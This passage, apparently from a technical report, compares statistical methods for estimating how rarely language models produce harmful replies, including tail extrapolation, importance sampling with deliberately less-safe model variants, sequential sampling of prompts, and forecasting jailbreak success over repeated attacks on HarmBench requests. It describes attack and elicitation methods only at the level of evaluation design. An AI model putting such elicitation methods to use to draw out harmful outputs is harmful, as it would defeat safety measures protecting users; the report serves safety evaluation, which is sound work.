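| 0.1 | 1.5 | 162% | 283% | 316% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 109% | 165% | 183% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 28% | 30% | 32% |

At an expected count of 0.1, extrapolation is as accurate as counting with almost four times as many outputs. The estimate is still rough, because even with a perfectly exponential tail, a 95% range extends a factor of about 11 either side of the true p, compared with a factor of 4 at an expected count of 1.

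Using more scores reduces the variance but includes less extreme outputs. With m = 50, the variance at an expected count of 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.33. In a sample of 300, however, this puts the cut-off at about the 83rd percentile, where the scores may be weak evidence about the tail.

The larger risk is that the tail isn't exponential. Suppose the evaluator fits the top 20 of 300 scores and the true p is 0.001. If the scores are normally distributed, the fitted line gives a probability about 1.8 times too high. If the tail is heavy, with the probability eventually falling as 1/x², even a fit with the correct average excess gives a probability about 19 times too low. Taking logs of the scores before fitting largely removes the heavy-tail error. With the tail shapes that Zhou estimated for toxicity scores on a logit scale, the estimate would range from about right to twice too high, provided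 the same shape held from the cut-off upward.

The evaluator could also estimate the tail's shape by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution instead of an exponential one. This protects against assuming the wrong shape but makes the estimate much less precise far from the data. If there are 20 scores and the true tail is exponential, the variance of the log-estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at an expected count of 1, and from 1.5 to 5.3 at an expected count of 0.1, according to the usual large-sample formula.

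### How well extrapolation has worked

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the idea to language models. They score queries rather than outputs, using the elicitation probability p_e, the chance that a query produces a given behavior. They transform p_e to −ln(−ln p_e) and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each value. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast for much larger numbers of queries.

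Most of their tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed scores.

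Their forecasts of the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold are closer to the evaluator's problem. They made these forecasts only when the sample was expected to contain fewer than one query above the threshold. The average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, or a factor of six to seven. Fitting all the scores gave errors of 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten, because a curve that fits most of the scores well can be badly wrong in the tail.

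Elicitation probabilities contain much more information than one graded reply per query, but estimating them can take a lot of computation. For most tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one fixed answer directly from the model's token probabilities. When they counted any reply with useful instructions, they had to sample at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. They also tested the method only on new queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum's results showed that the same straight-line forecast can be consistently too low for other scores.

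Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions*. They calculate how many observations each method needs for a given relative accuracy. To estimate a probability p to within 10% in 95% of samples, counting needs roughly 480/p observations, or 480 million if p is one in a million. If the distribution is known to be exponential, their bound for the same accuracy is about 150,000.

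That advantage disappears when the method has to estimate the shape of a heavy tail. Ahn and colleagues fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to data simulated from one with ξ = 0.5. For probabilities of one in a million or higher, the fit needed more observations than counting did. When the data came from another heavy-tailed distribution, which approaches the generalized Pareto shape only far out in the tail, more than a billion observations were not enough to bring the fit within 10% of a probability of about one in a million.

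The estimated probability can depend heavily on which curve is fitted. For data with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2, a fitted normal distribution puts the probability of exceeding 16.3 at 4.2 in a million. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data puts it about 1,000 times higher.

These results are consistent with the table above. An accuracy of 10% takes a large sample, where a small error in the assumed shape matters more than random error. An evaluator who expects only 0.1 harmful outputs in the sample would be satisfied with the right power of ten, which counting can't provide. Extrapolation is therefore most useful when the sample is small and the threshold is not far beyond the highest scores. When the sample is large enough to expect ten harmful outputs, extrapolation can reduce the error only slightly, and its bias remains.

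### Importance sampling

Instead of assuming a shape for the tail, an evaluator can sample from a different distribution in which harm is more common. In importance sampling, the replies come from an altered version of the model that is more prone to the behavior. Each harmful reply then gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With k replies, the estimate is

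(1/k) Σ wᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can.

Suppose p is 0.0001 and the altered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time. A sample of 500 replies would contain 0.05 harmful ones on average if it came from the original model, and about 100 if it came from the altered model. If every harmful reply had the same weight, 0.0005, the weighted estimate would have a relative standard error of about 9%, compared with about 450% for counting harmful replies in the original model's sample.

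In practice, the weights vary because each reply's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the original model were 1% more likely than the altered one to choose each of 500 tokens, the weight would be about 145. The altered model therefore has to stay close to the original while producing harmful replies much more often.

Angell and colleagues used this method for the 313 harmful requests described earlier. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and they report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies. They used yes/no labels, so the method doesn't need a fine severity scale or informative near misses. But it requires access to the model's weights, and an evaluator has to use some replies to tune the altered version.

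Their check is weakest for the rarest harms. The reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, which contain only one harmful reply on average when p is 10⁻⁴. The comparison also excluded requests whose reference value was zero, so it can't show how accurate the method is for them.

An independent test gave worse results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with a total budget of 1,024 samples per run. They tested three categories of harmful request, for which the probability of a harmful reply was between 0.25% and 3.8%. The average of five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. By the counting formula, the average of five plain samples of the same size would typically be off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. In two of the categories, the altered model gave harmful replies less often than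 the original did, so the tuning had evidently failed. These harms were also fairly common, which leaves less room for improvement.

A more dangerous failure occurs when the altered model finds only some kinds of harm. Suppose half of the true risk of 0.0001 comes from a kind of reply that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 attempts. In 99.5% of samples of 500, no such reply appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a single such reply, with a weight of 5, raises the estimate to about 100 times the true value. The estimate is unbiased, but an evaluator with one sample of 500 would almost always see a stable, plausible number that is too low.

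Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and design their method to limit it. They tested it on more than 300 rare events whose probabilities they could establish independently, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included, in their most easily verified tests, which used events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, on average 95% of estimates were within 1.2 powers of ten of the true probability. The efficiency gain is much larger than any gain from smoothing, but the events were simpler than a judge's verdict on a harmful reply.

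Changing the definition of harm can also make importance samples unsuitable. Liu and colleagues set up two importance-sampling methods for stories with toxicity scores above 5, then used the same samples for a threshold of 3. The estimates were about 60% too low because the altered model seldom produced stories with scores between 3 and 5. An evaluator who plans to report several thresholds should tune the altered model for the lowest one. Smoothed estimates avoid this problem because their scores come from the original model.

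The evaluator can also change how prompts are drawn. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues concentrated sampling on versions of math problems that a model was likely to get wrong, and needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with uniform sampling. Harmful replies may not cluster as predictably across prompts.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri combine altered sampling with extrapolation. They measure how often a series of models between the original and a less safe version comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. With up to 30 times fewer replies, the method was as good as plain sampling at separating requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did. This tested the ranking of requests on one model with 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish that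 the estimated probabilities were accurate. The trend was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Pernice and Aranguri warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

All these methods produce harmful behavior on purpose. This may be acceptable for text in a closed test, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it can be dangerous when the failures are severe. An agent with access to real accounts or files could cause such failures.

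### Sequential sampling

Sequential sampling, also called multilevel splitting or subset simulation, uses near misses as smoothing does, but it generates new samples from them instead of giving them fractional weights. It splits a small probability into a product of larger ones:

P(X > t) = P(X > b₁) × P(X > b₂ | X > b₁) × … × P(X > t | X > b_last),

where the levels b₁, b₂ and so on rise toward the threshold. A typical procedure has four steps:

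1. Draw 1,000 prompts and score the model's replies. Set b₁ so that a tenth of the scores exceed it.
2. Keep the 100 prompts above b₁ and make small random changes to them. Accept a changed prompt only if its score is still above b₁, and otherwise repeat the old one. Continue until there are 1,000 again.
3. Set the next level so that a tenth of the new scores exceed it, and repeat.
4. When at least a tenth of the scores exceed t, multiply the shares from all the levels.

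For p = 0.001, sequential sampling takes three levels and 2,800 evaluations. If the samples at each level were independent, each level would add 0.009 to the relative variance, giving a relative standard error of 16%, compared with 60% for counting with 2,800 outputs. The real error of sequential sampling is larger than 16% because many of the later prompts are derived from the same few earlier ones.

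Eshra and colleagues used this procedure to estimate how often models produce replies of at least 20,000 tokens or highly repetitive text. They report needing as few as 200 evaluations, but only for behaviors with an estimated probability of at least 0.1, where they stopped after plain sampling. Rarer behaviors took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. For OLMo-3-7B, for example, the levels for reply length were 479 and 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the final samples reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.004.

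The method needs only prompts and replies, so it also works on models available only through an API. With 3,700 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated a probability of 0.00023 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would write at least 6,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget would have produced about one such reply. In four comparisons on other models, the average of five sequential runs fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for probabilities much lower than those they could check.

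These probabilities refer to an artificial population of prompts. A model turns 200 random numbers into the tokens of each prompt, so the evaluator can change a prompt slightly by nudging the numbers. The choice of model changed some estimates more than fiftyfold. An evaluator interested in ordinary users' prompts would need a way to alter a prompt slightly and still have one that an ordinary user might write.

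Coarse scores are a problem here, as they are for smoothing. If many replies tie at the same score, the evaluator can't place a level that exactly a tenth of them exceed, and Eshra and colleagues note that such ties can bias the estimate. A five-point harm scale may have no useful levels between refusal and harm. A gap in the scores is less of a problem than for smoothing, as long as small changes to a prompt can move the reply's score across the gap.

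When the prompt is fixed and the replies are random, the evaluator can apply the same idea while the model is writing. Liu and colleagues pause generation at intervals, copy partial replies that look more likely to become harmful, and drop some of the others. They adjust the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased even if the guide, the score used to pick which replies to copy, is poor, but a poor guide increases the variance. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ under a very small model, three guides based partly on the model's internal state made the method 1.0 to 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score alone made it only 0.38 times as efficient, because it is seldom possible to predict a story's ending from its early fragments.

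Parulekar and Liu instead apply sequential sampling to the model's internal activations. They have to assume a distribution for those activations, so their estimate is unbiased only if that distribution is right.

### Pooling across prompts

An evaluator who samples several replies to each prompt may want to know how many prompts would eventually produce harm. Counting harmful replies does badly because it treats a prompt with none in 100 attempts as safe. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called SABER, which assumes that the risks of individual prompts follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β.

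The fitted distribution gives each prompt a more reasonable estimate. A prompt with k harmful replies in n attempts has an estimated risk of

(k + α)/(n + α + β).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, a prompt with no harmful replies in 100 attempts gets 0.4%, and one with a single harmful reply gets 1.3%. To forecast the share of prompts that fail at least once in N attempts, Feng and colleagues start from the share S that failed at least once in n:

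1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^α.

If 60% of prompts fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the share of requests that would produce a harmful output within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, which uses each request's observed rate. In one case the true share was 75.2%, and SABER forecast 74.3% while the baseline forecast 63.4%. Halving the number of requests to 80 raised SABER's average error only slightly, from 1.7 to 2.1 points.

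Pooling does not solve the problem of a small expected count. The average of the fitted Beta distribution stays close to the overall share of harmful replies, so the estimate of p for the whole population of prompts hardly improves. Feng and colleagues had many harmful replies to fit, since the attacks eventually succeeded on at least 72% of requests in every setting. An evaluator with only one or two harmful replies in total would struggle to estimate α and β.

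The Beta assumption also implies that every harmful request will eventually succeed if it is repeated enough times. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a large share of harmful requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, and a single Beta distribution did not fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore added a separate group of requests with zero risk. Data from 100 attempts can't reliably distinguish zero risk from a risk of one in 10,000, so forecasts for very large numbers of attempts depend heavily on how the statistical model treats this group.

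### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how much access the evaluator has to the model. An evaluator who has 300 scores and can't collect more is limited to smoothing and extrapolation. One who can query the model a few thousand times and vary the prompts can also use sequential sampling. A developer with access to the weights can use importance sampling, but should compare it with plain sampling on a more common harm before relying on it for a rare one. The gains in the table below are in different quantities, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

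| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Gain | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Scores | Density changes gradually near the threshold | Worth up to about 25% more outputs (calculated for an exponential tail) | Too few near misses |
| Exponential extrapolation | Scores | Tail is exponential from the cut-off to the threshold | Worth two to four times as many outputs at expected counts of 1 to 0.1 (calculated) | Wrong tail shape; far too low for heavy tails |
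| Extrapolation from elicitation probabilities | Token probabilities or many replies per query | Straight-line tail; new queries resemble the old ones | Within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Unusual queries missing from the sample |
| Importance sampling | Model weights | Altered model produces every important kind of harm | 10 to 20 times fewer replies (Angell and colleagues) | Stable-looking estimate that misses a kind of harm |
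| Sequential sampling | Prompts and replies | Small changes can lead from mild to severe outputs | Probabilities down to about 0.0002 from 3,700 evaluations (Eshra and colleagues) | Tied scores or a poor guide |
| Pooling across prompts | Repeated replies to many prompts | Prompt risks follow a Beta distribution | Forecast error of 1.7 points instead of 12 (Feng and colleagues) | Prompts with no risk; little help with overall p |
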